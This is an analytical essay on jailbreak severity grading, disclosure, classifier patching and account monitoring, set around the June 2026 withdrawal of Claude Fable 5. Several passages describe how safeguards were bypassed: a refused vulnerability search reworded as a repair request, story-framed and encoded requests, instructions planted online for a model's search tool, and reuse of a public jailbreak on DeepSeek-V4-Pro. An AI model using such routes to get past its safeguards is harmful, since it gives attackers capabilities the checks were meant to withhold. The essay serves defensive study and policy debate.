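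Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies it applies to will lack credibility, just as scoring systems run by software vendors would. The essay recommends handing the work to an established industry organisation, preferably OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security standards. OWASP is developing the *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System*, which covers a wider range of AI flaws, including poisoned training data. It is based on the view that CVSS does not adequately capture attacks that manipulate a model through crafted inputs. The essay's author is a founding member of that project and admits to being biased. The other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the companies' influence but not remove it.

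Resilient Cyber is more persuasive when it argues that Anthropic's axes leave out what the jailbroken system has access to. The same jailbreak matters far more in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. The omission is serious when an attacker jailbreaks somebody else's agent and uses the agent's existing access. It is less of a problem in the case Anthropic mostly has in mind, where the attacker is an ordinary user who wants help against some other target.

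CNAS would have two US government bodies grade jailbreaks: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, and the National Security Agency. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants and run it against other companies' models before grading it. The results from other companies' models would supply much of the evidence needed for a fair baseline. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, calls for official hazard levels for AI models, like those for nuclear facilities, with independent examiners inside the companies. The proposal concerns how dangerous a model is rather than how severe a jailbreak is, but examiners with that access could also check jailbreak grades.

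The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to create a safety standards body without government oversight, perhaps by early 2027.

Government graders would not be neutral either. They would have a reason to grade high, because an official who dismisses a jailbreak that criminals later use will face much more blame than one who raises a false alarm. The best arrangement is probably for the developer to grade first, because it is fastest. An outside body that can see the actual output would then be able to raise or lower the grade, whereas Anthropic's draft allows changes in only one direction.

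### From cybersecurity to biology

A version of the scale for biology would need new examples and a different way to estimate capability gain. In cybersecurity, a grader can estimate the gain by running other tools on the same code, but in biology the comparison usually requires human participants. The Frontier Model Forum's guide to biology tests describes controlled studies that compare how far people get using a model with how far others get using existing resources such as internet search. Some of these studies take place in laboratories, and none could produce results within days of a jailbreak report, so a grader would have to rely on older studies and expert opinion.

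Ease of weaponization would also need a new definition. Under the draft, a jailbreak that works on the first prompt scores high because the user needs little skill with language models. In a software attack, the model's output may be nearly all the attacker needs, but someone who wants a biological weapon still has to obtain materials and equipment and do difficult laboratory work, much of which depends on practical knowledge that written instructions leave out. The Forum's guide treats these as separate stages and tests whether a model helps with each.

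The preference for experts probably has to be removed as well. A few trained specialists could already do some of the things that biology safeguards are meant to prevent, and a major fear is that a model will let many more people do them. An axis that gives less credit for helping novices would underrate the jailbreaks most relevant to that fear.

Public knowledge also has different consequences in biology. Publishing the Log4Shell vulnerability showed defenders what to fix, and a fix exists. If a method for making a dangerous pathogen became public, a jailbreak that revealed it would also score zero for capability gain, but no equivalent patch could protect people. The zero would mean only that blocking the answer no longer helps. A biology scale should therefore record how harmful the output could be separately from how much the jailbreak adds, and give less weight to breadth and discoverability,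 since one attacker with one pathogen might be enough to cause severe harm.

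## How a jailbreak is patched and the model redeployed

A severity grade indicates how urgently a developer should deal with a jailbreak. The usual remedy is called a patch, a term AI companies borrowed from software, where its meaning is more definite.

Programmers patch a program by changing the lines that contain the flaw. The Log4Shell vulnerability, for example, came from a Log4j feature that could fetch data from an outside address named in a log message. The first fix was incomplete, so the maintainers removed the feature, which few people needed, in the next release.

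A developer patches a jailbreak by changing the safeguards around the model, usually by retraining a classifier on examples of the bypass. The new classifier blocks most requests like those examples, but it misses a few and also blocks some harmless requests that look similar. Engineers cannot remove the harmful use from the model itself and keep the legitimate one, because Fable 5 uses the same skill to find flaws in code whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them.

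One advantage of hosted models over ordinary software is that the developer replaces the classifier on its own servers, so every user gets the new version at once. Companies that used Log4j had to find and update each copy themselves, and some took months.

### Hearing about a jailbreak

Developers learn about jailbreaks from their own red-teamers, stored traffic and outsiders. When Anthropic opened its HackerOne programme for Fable 5, it also said it was creating a team to watch its key reporting channels around the clock. It promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them.

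Bounties and open reporting channels help most when well-meaning people find jailbreaks before malicious ones do. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rapid Response* that a developer is more likely to patch in time if most discoverers mean well and use much the same methods as those who don't. These conditions are plausible for tricks that circulate on social media, but much less so for a state-backed group that develops its own methods and tells nobody.

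Someone who finds a software flaw normally tells the vendor and sets a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish it. This practice doesn't suit jailbreaks well. A hosted service may be able to change its classifier in days, but nobody can say exactly when a jailbreak counts as fixed. One prompt may also work on several companies' models, including some that their developers cannot patch. FAR.AI therefore tells developers about weaknesses they can patch, and tells the wider community about those that remain unpatched or that no one can patch (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*).

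0DIN runs disclosure as a business, in which vendors use its reports to patch their systems and paying customers can read them hundreds of days before the public. Its *Public Disclosures* page listed 61 published reports and 601 hidden ones. Early notice helps a company that has built a product on a vulnerable model add its own defences. But it also lets information about an unpatched jailbreak circulate among customers for a long time, so the risk of misuse depends heavily on how carefully 0DIN chooses them.

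Pliny the Liberator has usually made his results public, and sometimes publication is part of the attack. The Stack, a technology news site, reports his claim that he made Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max produce obscene song lyrics. He said the model's search tool had picked up instructions he had planted on the internet months earlier. Text posted online today may therefore end up in the prompt of a model built later.

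In July 2026, however, Pliny claimed to have a universal technique and withheld it. Secrecy keeps other people from copying a technique. If he also kept it from developers, they could not reproduce it or train a classifier on it, and outsiders could not check whether it worked.

Later test results do not show whether Pliny's claim is true. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in mid-July, but it tried combinations of known building blocks, which might not include a new technique. Anthropic's September assurance about Fable 5.1 might not cover a secret technique either, because it may not count as critical. Pliny could have had the claim checked privately by showing the technique to a body such as AISI.

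### Reproducing the jailbreak and buying time

Staff who receive a report first try to reproduce the result. They need the exact prompt, the model version and the account settings. With Fable 5, they also have to check which model answered, because Opus handles blocked requests. Screenshots often leave out all of these details. Staff also need to run the prompt several times, because a model's answers vary.

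Triage comes next. In the report that led to the June order, Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic says every other model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. That suggests a capability gain of about zero on the company's own scale, and such a finding would normally have been among the lowest priorities. Anthropic dealt with it immediately because the order had taken the model offline.

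Retraining and testing a classifier takes time, so a developer may begin with a cruder stopgap. The developer can block the jailbreak's exact wording, tighten the classifier's threshold, send a whole subject to the fallback model, suspend the accounts that used the technique or, most drastically, withdraw the model. These measures are quick, but they all have drawbacks. For example, an attacker can reword a blocked phrase, and sending a whole subject to the fallback model keeps everyone who works on that subject from using the main one.

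Anthropic has promised to begin deploying early mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. That is a very high threshold for acting before the full patch is ready. Restricting a few accounts takes little effort and is easy to reverse, so it makes sense in much less severe cases too.

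### Training on variants

Suppose a pupil at the hypothetical school gets an exam answer by asking the chatbot for a story in which a teacher reads it aloud. If the school blocks only that exact request, the pupil can replace the teacher with a newsreader, but blocking every story set in a classroom would also turn away pupils doing their English homework. The school needs a filter that recognises other forms of the trick and allows real stories, and it needs many examples of both to train one.

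Peng and colleagues tested a way to produce those examples from a single successful jailbreak of each type. They gave a language model one example of each of six known types, including encoded requests and long conversations that drift towards a forbidden subject. The model summarised the strategy behind each example and imitated it for other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per type. The researchers then used the imitations and harmless queries to retrain a small classifier that reads each request before the main model does.

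The success rate of the same six types of attack fell by an average of 99.6%. The researchers also tested variants that were not among the defence's examples, such as Morse code when the examples had used other ciphers. The success rate of these variants fell by 93.6%.

Across both sets of attacks, about 12% succeeded when the researchers retrained the classifier without imitations, and about 1.3% succeeded when they retrained it with all of them. A simpler defence, in which a language model wrote text patterns to match known attacks, worked well on familiar attacks but much less well on new variants.

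Patching hardly affected harmless requests in this experiment, but that result probably doesn't carry over to cybersecurity. The harmless queries came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations filtered to remove inappropriate content, so few of them would have looked like attacks, whereas a security engineer's ordinary work often does. Peng and colleagues also retrained the classifier on WildChat queries, which they acknowledge partly explains why it handled them so well.

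The models in the study are now old, and the attackers did not adapt to the patch. Peng and colleagues warn that people who know how a developer responds to jailbreaks may design new ones around that response. Even so, the results are a good reason to generate variants, because doing so takes few resources and a classifier that learns only from the original report is much weaker.

### The classifier of June 2026

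Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that lacks the detail an attacker would need.

To judge a patch, readers need to know how often it stops the reported technique, how often it stops variants, and how many more harmless requests it blocks. Anthropic published a figure only for the reported technique. It said the new classifier flags routine coding and debugging more often, but did not say by how much.

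Independent testers had run into many blocks before the patch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback rate of 100% for Fable 5 at launch on ProgramBench, a programming test. Even a small increase in blocks would annoy professional programmers.

CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree both versions are "extraordinarily strong". This is reassuring about Fable 5 in general, but it doesn't show how much the patch improved the safeguards.

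While the model was offline, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI #173* that nobody could fix this jailbreak because no one can separate offensive from defensive ability so finely. He concluded that Anthropic could either stop trying to block such requests or take away much of Fable's ability to code. He was right that the two abilities can't be separated so finely, and the extra blocks on routine coding are a mild form of the second outcome. But Anthropic was able to block one technique and keep a model that could still write code, with some inconvenience to programmers. His objection applies much more strongly to the White House's wider demand that Anthropic eliminate bypasses altogether.

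If Anthropic's triage was right, the patch prevented very little harm, because an attacker could get the same output from many other models. It may still have blocked a first step towards a worse jailbreak, but it made things harder for programmers.

Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services first, on July 1, and access through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds was to follow as quickly as possible. It probably chose that order more for logistical reasons than out of caution, but a staged return also lets a developer see how many harmless requests a new classifier blocks before all customers regain access.

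### What "over 99%" means

If the classifier missed 1% of attempts, slightly more than Anthropic's figure of "over 99%" allows, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, as in the earlier example of attack success rates. If it missed only 0.1%, which is consistent with "over 99%", that chance would be about 10%.

Real attempts are not independent. A classifier normally gives the same text the same score each time, so resending a blocked prompt may not help, and a prompt that gets through once may get through again. To see how much this matters, suppose a developer tests two patches, each on 100 wordings of a jailbreak, and both block 99% of attempts.

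| | Patch A: every wording works 1% of the time | Patch B: one wording always works and the other 99 never do |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success from one random wording, sent 100 times | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of success from sending each wording once | 63% | 100% |
| Chance per try after someone publishes a successful wording | 1% | 100% |

Patch B works better than Patch A against someone who repeats one prompt, but far worse against someone who tries new wordings and shares what works. Most real patches probably fall between the two, because some classifiers read the model's answer, which varies even when the prompt stays the same.

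*Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024) describes a classifier that behaved rather like Patch B. The researchers wanted to stop a model from helping people make bombs, and they invited the public to attack it. Participants found six workable attacks in over 3,000 attempts, a success rate of about 0.2%, and the researchers used the six attacks to improve the classifier's written instructions. But when they ran a fixed set of known jailbreaks against the classifier, one written by a person got through consistently, so an attacker who had that prompt would succeed far more often than 0.2% of the time.

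### Why account monitoring matters

A classifier that misses 1% of jailbreak attempts can still be useful, because the attempts it blocks leave a record. Suppose a service suspends an account after ten blocked attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding within ten attempts and will need about ten accounts on average to get one answer. A task that requires 20 such answers would take about 200 accounts. Sun and colleagues showed that attackers can spread their requests across accounts, but opening hundreds costs money and may attract attention.

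If an attacker has a prompt that always gets past the classifier, a rule that suspends accounts based on the number of blocked requests never suspends theirs. The developer then depends on checks that review conversations afterwards, such as Claude's self-assessments.

False positives also make a block weaker evidence that a user is attempting a jailbreak. Suppose a new classifier wrongly blocks one in 200 coding requests. A programmer who sends 100 requests a day would collect ten blocks in about 20 days. If the developer suspended accounts after ten blocks, it would soon ban its most active legitimate customers, so it has to look at how fast the blocks accumulate and what the requests contain. A patch like the June classifier can therefore catch more attempts at a known jailbreak while making it harder to distinguish the people behind them from ordinary users.

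Monitoring also shows when a patch is going out of date. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), researchers trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data and tracked its performance for another nine. It got worse as successful jailbreaks changed. Error rates stayed fairly low, but the researchers argue that a real service needs extremely low ones.

Retraining the detector every week on conversations labelled by people would help, but labelling is expensive. The researchers instead trained the detector on its own judgements. This risked reinforcing its mistakes, but jailbreaks in their data changed slowly enough for the detector to keep up. AI agents that design new attacks may make jailbreaks change faster.

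### Loosening a classifier

Anthropic made the opposite adjustment in August 2026, when it loosened the biology classifier and cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

The steps resembled those for a patch. Staff described harmless uses in detail in the classifier's constitution and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. After retraining the classifier, staff checked that it still generally blocked harmful requests and dual-use research.

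In June, Anthropic published a block rate for the reported technique but no false-positive rate. In August, it published the fall in fallbacks but no miss rate for the new classifier. A developer can block more attacks or reduce fallbacks just by moving the threshold, so readers need both measures to tell a better classifier from a looser one.

Failing to block a harmful request matters more in biology. Anthropic found in its assessments that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they could not find elsewhere, whereas the June finding involved flaws that other models could also identify. Loosening a classifier may let through jailbreaks that failed only because the old version blocked nearly everything. Old jailbreaks are therefore worth retesting after every update, whether it makes the safeguards stricter or looser.

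### Holding back the model

Even a quick patch arrives after somebody has found the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues say that relying on rapid patching may be inadequate when a single answer could cause substantial harm. Rapid patching works better when an attacker needs a long series of answers. If one answer might be enough to cause such harm, the developer can keep the model from the public until the safeguards are ready.

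In April 2026, Anthropic revealed Mythos but withheld it from the public. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that the company considered it too dangerous to release, partly because it was so good at bypassing cybersecurity defences. Two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with very broad classifiers.

By August, developers were again withholding or delaying models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to offer outsiders a model it called Model 2. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber abilities, then released it the following month.

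In November Anthropic announced a broader pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had recently stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause had delayed some launches.

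The same essay also announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says the company primarily wanted time to protect the model's files and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. This delay is separate from the release pause, which concerns classifiers for models Anthropic could otherwise sell, but CyberScoop treats the two as a single six-week delay.

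A release pause is also easier to verify than a pretraining delay, because anyone can see whether a new model has gone on sale. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pretraining delay was only a normal gap between training runs, and outsiders can't readily find out. It will be harder to judge whether the classifiers are good enough when Anthropic resumes releases.

The result of a pause depends on how the company uses the time. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), Amodei said that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, which suggests that investors did not object.

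Withholding a model from release keeps outside attackers from using it, which no patch can guarantee. It does not affect models already on sale, and it leaves the risks of internal use, which can be considerable. Axios reports that Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, although the company had no plans to sell it.

### Models that nobody can recall

A developer can patch a model, suspend users' accounts or withdraw the model only while it controls the computers the model runs on. It gives up that control over every downloaded copy when it publishes the files of an open-weight model. People can store, change and share the files, and a copy keeps working without a connection to the developer.

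The developer of a downloadable model can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. Companies that ran vulnerable copies of Log4j had a strong incentive to install the fix because they were the potential victims, but someone who downloads a model to misuse it benefits from keeping the old version.

In May 2026 Struppek and colleagues reported a test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model refused every harmful request they made directly. They then used three kinds of attack to make requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Each kind of attack got answers at least 98% of the time in every field.

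The easiest attack was also the most successful. It used a jailbreak that somebody had written for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media. The jailbreak worked on V4-Pro 100% of the time without any changes, and using it took about 15 minutes of effort. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

Struppek and colleagues ran all their attacks through DeepSeek's own online service. DeepSeek could have put a classifier in front of that service to block the jailbreak, which was already public, or trained V4-Pro to refuse the old prompt before releasing it. If it tried either, it failed. The result is therefore evidence that DeepSeek patched poorly where it could have patched, though Struppek and colleagues present it as a warning about open-weight releases. Open weights do make the failure much harder to undo, because people who have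 downloaded V4-Pro can keep using the jailbreak whatever DeepSeek changes on its servers.

Developers of open-weight models need to do most of their safety work before release. They can still use two of the safeguards that GovAI describes, filtering the training data and testing the model. Filtering is especially useful because a jailbreak can't retrieve information that the model never learned, though a capable model may work some of it out. Running every known public jailbreak against a new model takes little effort, and would have exposed DeepSeek's problem in an afternoon. A developer could also offer the model only through its own service for the first few months, train it against the jailbreaks that users find, and then publish the weights.

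After an open-weight model is released, companies that host it can do more than its developer can. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people pay a company to run them. The host can check requests and answers, monitor accounts, and patch its own classifiers when it learns of a jailbreak. Two of the three models that Peng and colleagues protected were open-weight, one from Meta and one from Mistral. Their retrained classifier checked requests before they reached the models, which did not change.

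A host can also restrict which parts of the prompt its customers control. One of the attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro required the attacker to write the system message, and another also required writing the beginning of the model's reply. If the host offered these features only to customers it had checked, no one else could use either attack. The old public jailbreak needed only an ordinary user prompt, so the host would still need a classifier to stop it.

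Despite these measures, a determined attacker banned by one host can look for a less careful one that offers the same model, or rent servers and run it there without any safeguards. Smaller models run on a personal computer, where no company can check the requests.

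## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 from all users on June 12, 2026, three days after its release, because the US government had barred foreigners from using it. The company could do this in one evening because the model ran only on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. Before the model returned on July 1, Anthropic and the government argued about how dangerous one jailbreak was, and most of the evidence stayed private.

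### From release to shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which chosen organisations use Mythos models to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and nobody objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

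Relations between Anthropic and the Trump administration were already poor. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Glasswing then caused a second dispute. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

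The Post reported that before Fable 5 came out, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls, which are legal restrictions on giving foreigners access to a technology. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* suggests that the order may have been "locked and loaded". If so, the jailbreak gave officials an opportunity to impose controls that some of them already wanted.

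Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 in its first days and found a way past its safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a scheduled call with White House officials about another subject, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all leading models, not only Anthropic's.

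A source quoted by Politico gave a different account, in which the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, could not establish which account was right. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning.

Accounts from the White House and Anthropic differ on what happened on Friday, June 12. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* quotes a senior White House official who spoke of "begging them for hours to work with us". A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without explaining it, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

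Amodei then joined three calls with Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others, according to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter summarising Politico's reporting. He argued that the bypass was specific and did not threaten the rest of the safeguards. He asked for more time and information, but would not commit to withdrawing the model. Bessent warned him that he was making a bad decision.

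These accounts are compatible about the afternoon but conflict about the morning. A 90-minute deadline set at 1 p.m. expired at 2:30, and the Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21, so officials did let some hours pass before acting. But an official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get the model withdrawn, whereas Anthropic says officials first asked for Amodei around noon.

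Lutnick's letter required a government licence before any foreign national in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. Its older models stayed available.

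### Eighteen days of talks

Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place and no agreed next step. By Thursday, June 18, Politico was reporting work on a deal to restore access and set up a joint method for judging future jailbreaks.

Part of the difficulty was that officials had described at least three different conditions for lifting the order. David Sacks, a presidential adviser and formerly the administration's AI czar, wrote that Anthropic only had to fix the reported jailbreak. An official told Axios on the first night that the models had to stay locked down until the government hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). According to press accounts that Herrera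 and Nolan summarise, officials in the talks insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass.

Anthropic could meet the condition that Sacks described but had no control over whether the one reported in Axios was met. Nobody knows how to meet the demand for guardrails that no one can bypass, and Anthropic had said at Fable 5's launch that complete resistance was probably impossible. Officials may have meant something milder, such as a fix that also stopped obvious variants of the reported technique. If they meant it literally, the demand would keep any generally useful model offline indefinitely.

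On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, settling for less than a complete fix. Anthropic had by then trained its new classifier, which fixes one bypass but leaves others possible. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". He did not say there that bypasses had become impossible, and it is unclear whether the government had finished hardening its systems.

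Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on Wednesday, July 1. Bove (2026) called the result "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon has not publicly described its report, but Anthropic has, and so has Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who read a copy that Anthropic gave her. Moussouris is well qualified to judge the report because she sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee and has long experience with rules for disclosing software flaws. But Anthropic chose her, and she signed the open letter against the order.

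In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review code for security issues. Some of the code was open-source software with publicly recorded flaws, and the rest was new code in which the researchers had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they asked the models to fix the code instead. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

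Fixing a flaw requires finding it, so the second request produced much of what the first was meant to produce. Moussouris denies that this was a bypass, because defenders make the same request every day. Anthropic calls it a minor bypass. Anthropic's term fits better, because the safeguards blocked a task and rewording the request got it done. Moussouris is really objecting to where Anthropic put the boundary, which is a separate question from whether someone crossed it.

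The two accounts also differ over the scripts. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that in one case Fable 5 produced code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit a flaw, which sounds worse than a script for testing patches. The two may well be the same thing, since a common way to test a patch is to attack the old flaw and confirm that the attack now fails. The same script would demonstrate a successful attack if run on unpatched software. Still, Anthropic's first statement, on June 12, had mentioned only the discovery of a few known, minor flaws, not exploit code.

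Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, all found the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Eight models could write the demonstration, and the oldest was much less capable than Fable 5. Anthropic had also said in its June 12 statement that other public models found the flaws without any bypass. This makes the comparison fairer, since an attacker could have got the same help by asking those models directly.

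The comparison is good evidence about these particular flaws but weaker evidence about the technique. Anthropic ran it on its own product and did not publish the prompts or the number of attempts. Some of the flaws were already in public records, so a model might have recognised them from its training data. Recognition cannot explain success on the planted flaws, but someone at Amazon invented those, and they may have been easy to find. Tests on these two kinds of code could not show whether the same request would get Fable 5 to expose a flaw that no other model can find.

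The government has published less evidence. Sacks attributed the finding to a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government. According to We Got This Covered, which also drew on Politico, a senior White House official said that the NSA had verified Amazon's findings, and officials regarded this as "proof". The NSA's check deserves some weight because the agency employs many people who can recognize a useful exploit. But nobody has published enough to show whether "verified" means that NSA staff repeated the prompts and got the same answers, which Anthropic doesn't dispute, or that they judged the answers dangerous.

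A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Nolan's summary of the same outlet's reporting instead says the suspicion was that such a group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. The difference matters because a group with direct access to Mythos would not need to jailbreak Fable 5, and patching Fable 5 would not stop it. Neither report offers evidence, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House never raised Chinese access in the talks about the jailbreak.

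### The case for acting

Sacks gave the administration's fullest public account on June 13. He said that officials asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei replied it was not serious and refused, and that the administration then reluctantly issued the controls. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks also accused Anthropic of putting keeping a consumer product on sale ahead of safety, after it had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. He argued that it is hard to deny that a bypass is serious if it lets people operate a cyberweapon.

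Anthropic had done much to bring this about. In April it had judged the first version of Mythos too dangerous for general release, and in June it sold a new version to the public as Fable 5, relying on safeguards to make the release acceptable. An official who believed the company's warnings had good reason to be alarmed when a large technology firm reported a flaw in those safeguards. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, quoted by Kahn, wrote that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

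Amazon was also an unusually believable source, because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose money from a shutdown. With the calls from other companies and the NSA's check, officials had more than a rumour to go on that Friday afternoon. Waiting was also riskier than acting, because nobody can undo the theft of a hospital's records, whereas the government could restore access to a model within weeks.

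Mythos had reportedly broken into classified systems within hours, according to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. TechSpot wrote that Senator Mark Warner had disclosed Rudd's remarks, citing a report in The Economist. Such exercises usually start with testers who already have some access to the network, so the result does not mean that an outsider could do the same. It also concerned Mythos, not Fable 5 with its safeguards on, but it would have made any report of a gap between the two models sound urgent.

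The best technical argument for the order, which officials have not made in public, is that the gap Amazon's researchers revealed with simple flaws may also expose difficult ones. A classifier cannot determine in advance how hard the flaws in a piece of code are to find, so if it allows a repair request when they are easy, it may also allow one when only a Mythos-class model could find them. Anthropic itself says it would not want attackers to have a jailbreak that reliably found flaws no other model can find.

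Sacks's claim that Amodei refused to fix the problem is less well supported. Sacks said he believed it after talking with people inside and outside government, so it is not a first-hand account of the calls. In Politico's version, Amodei asked for time and information and would not promise a withdrawal, which is consistent with the company being willing to work on a patch. No one could have trained and tested a new classifier within the 90-minute deadline, so the only way to comply with "fix it or withdraw it" was to withdraw the model.

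Anthropic could have responded faster by sending nearly all security-related coding requests to the weaker Opus model for a few days while it worked on a patch. That would have annoyed programmers but left Fable 5 available for everything else. Neither side has said whether anyone proposed this. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the order, and complained of a "lack of seriousness" at the company. If Anthropic offered nothing that afternoon, the complaint is fair, even though the finding turned out to be minor.

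Anthropic's complaint that the government gave it no details also needs qualifying. Officials apparently gave only spoken evidence, and their letter did not explain the concern. But Anthropic had heard about the jailbreak directly from Amazon, and by that night it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order.

### The case against the order

Anthropic objected most strongly to the standard the order implied, that any narrow bypass justifies a recall. Every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to jailbreaks that work in specific circumstances, so the company argued that this standard would halt all new releases by every leading developer. It said it supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

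Officials answered the first part by telling Axios that other models on the market did not reach the level of Mythos and so did not pose the same threat. A recall rule that applies only above a certain level of ability would not stop ordinary releases, but it would apply to every later model as capable as Mythos, from any company. All of those models would have some narrow jailbreaks too. Anthropic's objection therefore holds for the models the government cares about, though not for the whole industry.

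Security specialists made a different argument in an open letter dated Sunday, June 14, and addressed to Lutnick and Cairncross. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led the group. The number of signatures grew quickly, so press reports give different totals:

| Report | Signatures |
|---|---|
| Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026) | More than 30 |
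| iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* | 42 |
| SC Media | More than 100 |
| PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* | More than 120 |

The letter's signers say that the jailbreak only enabled secure code review, which they do not consider an offensive ability, and that several other models offer the same help, including GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet, and Kimi. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* adds that the order left out OpenAI's Daybreak, which finds and patches flaws in a similar way. The signers also argue that Chinese open-weight models are only months behind. On this view, taking Mythos-class models away from defenders does not hinder attackers and amounts to "unilateral disarmament", a phrase reported by iTnews.

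The signers know a great deal about attacks and defences, and many of them use these models at work. But Moussouris wrote that her fellow signers had not read Amazon's paper, so they were not judging the evidence behind the order. She wrote that they were staking their reputations on the conviction that nothing in the paper could justify the damage to defence. The letter is therefore good evidence about the harm the shutdown did and about what other models can do, but it adds little to Moussouris's own account of what the paper contains.

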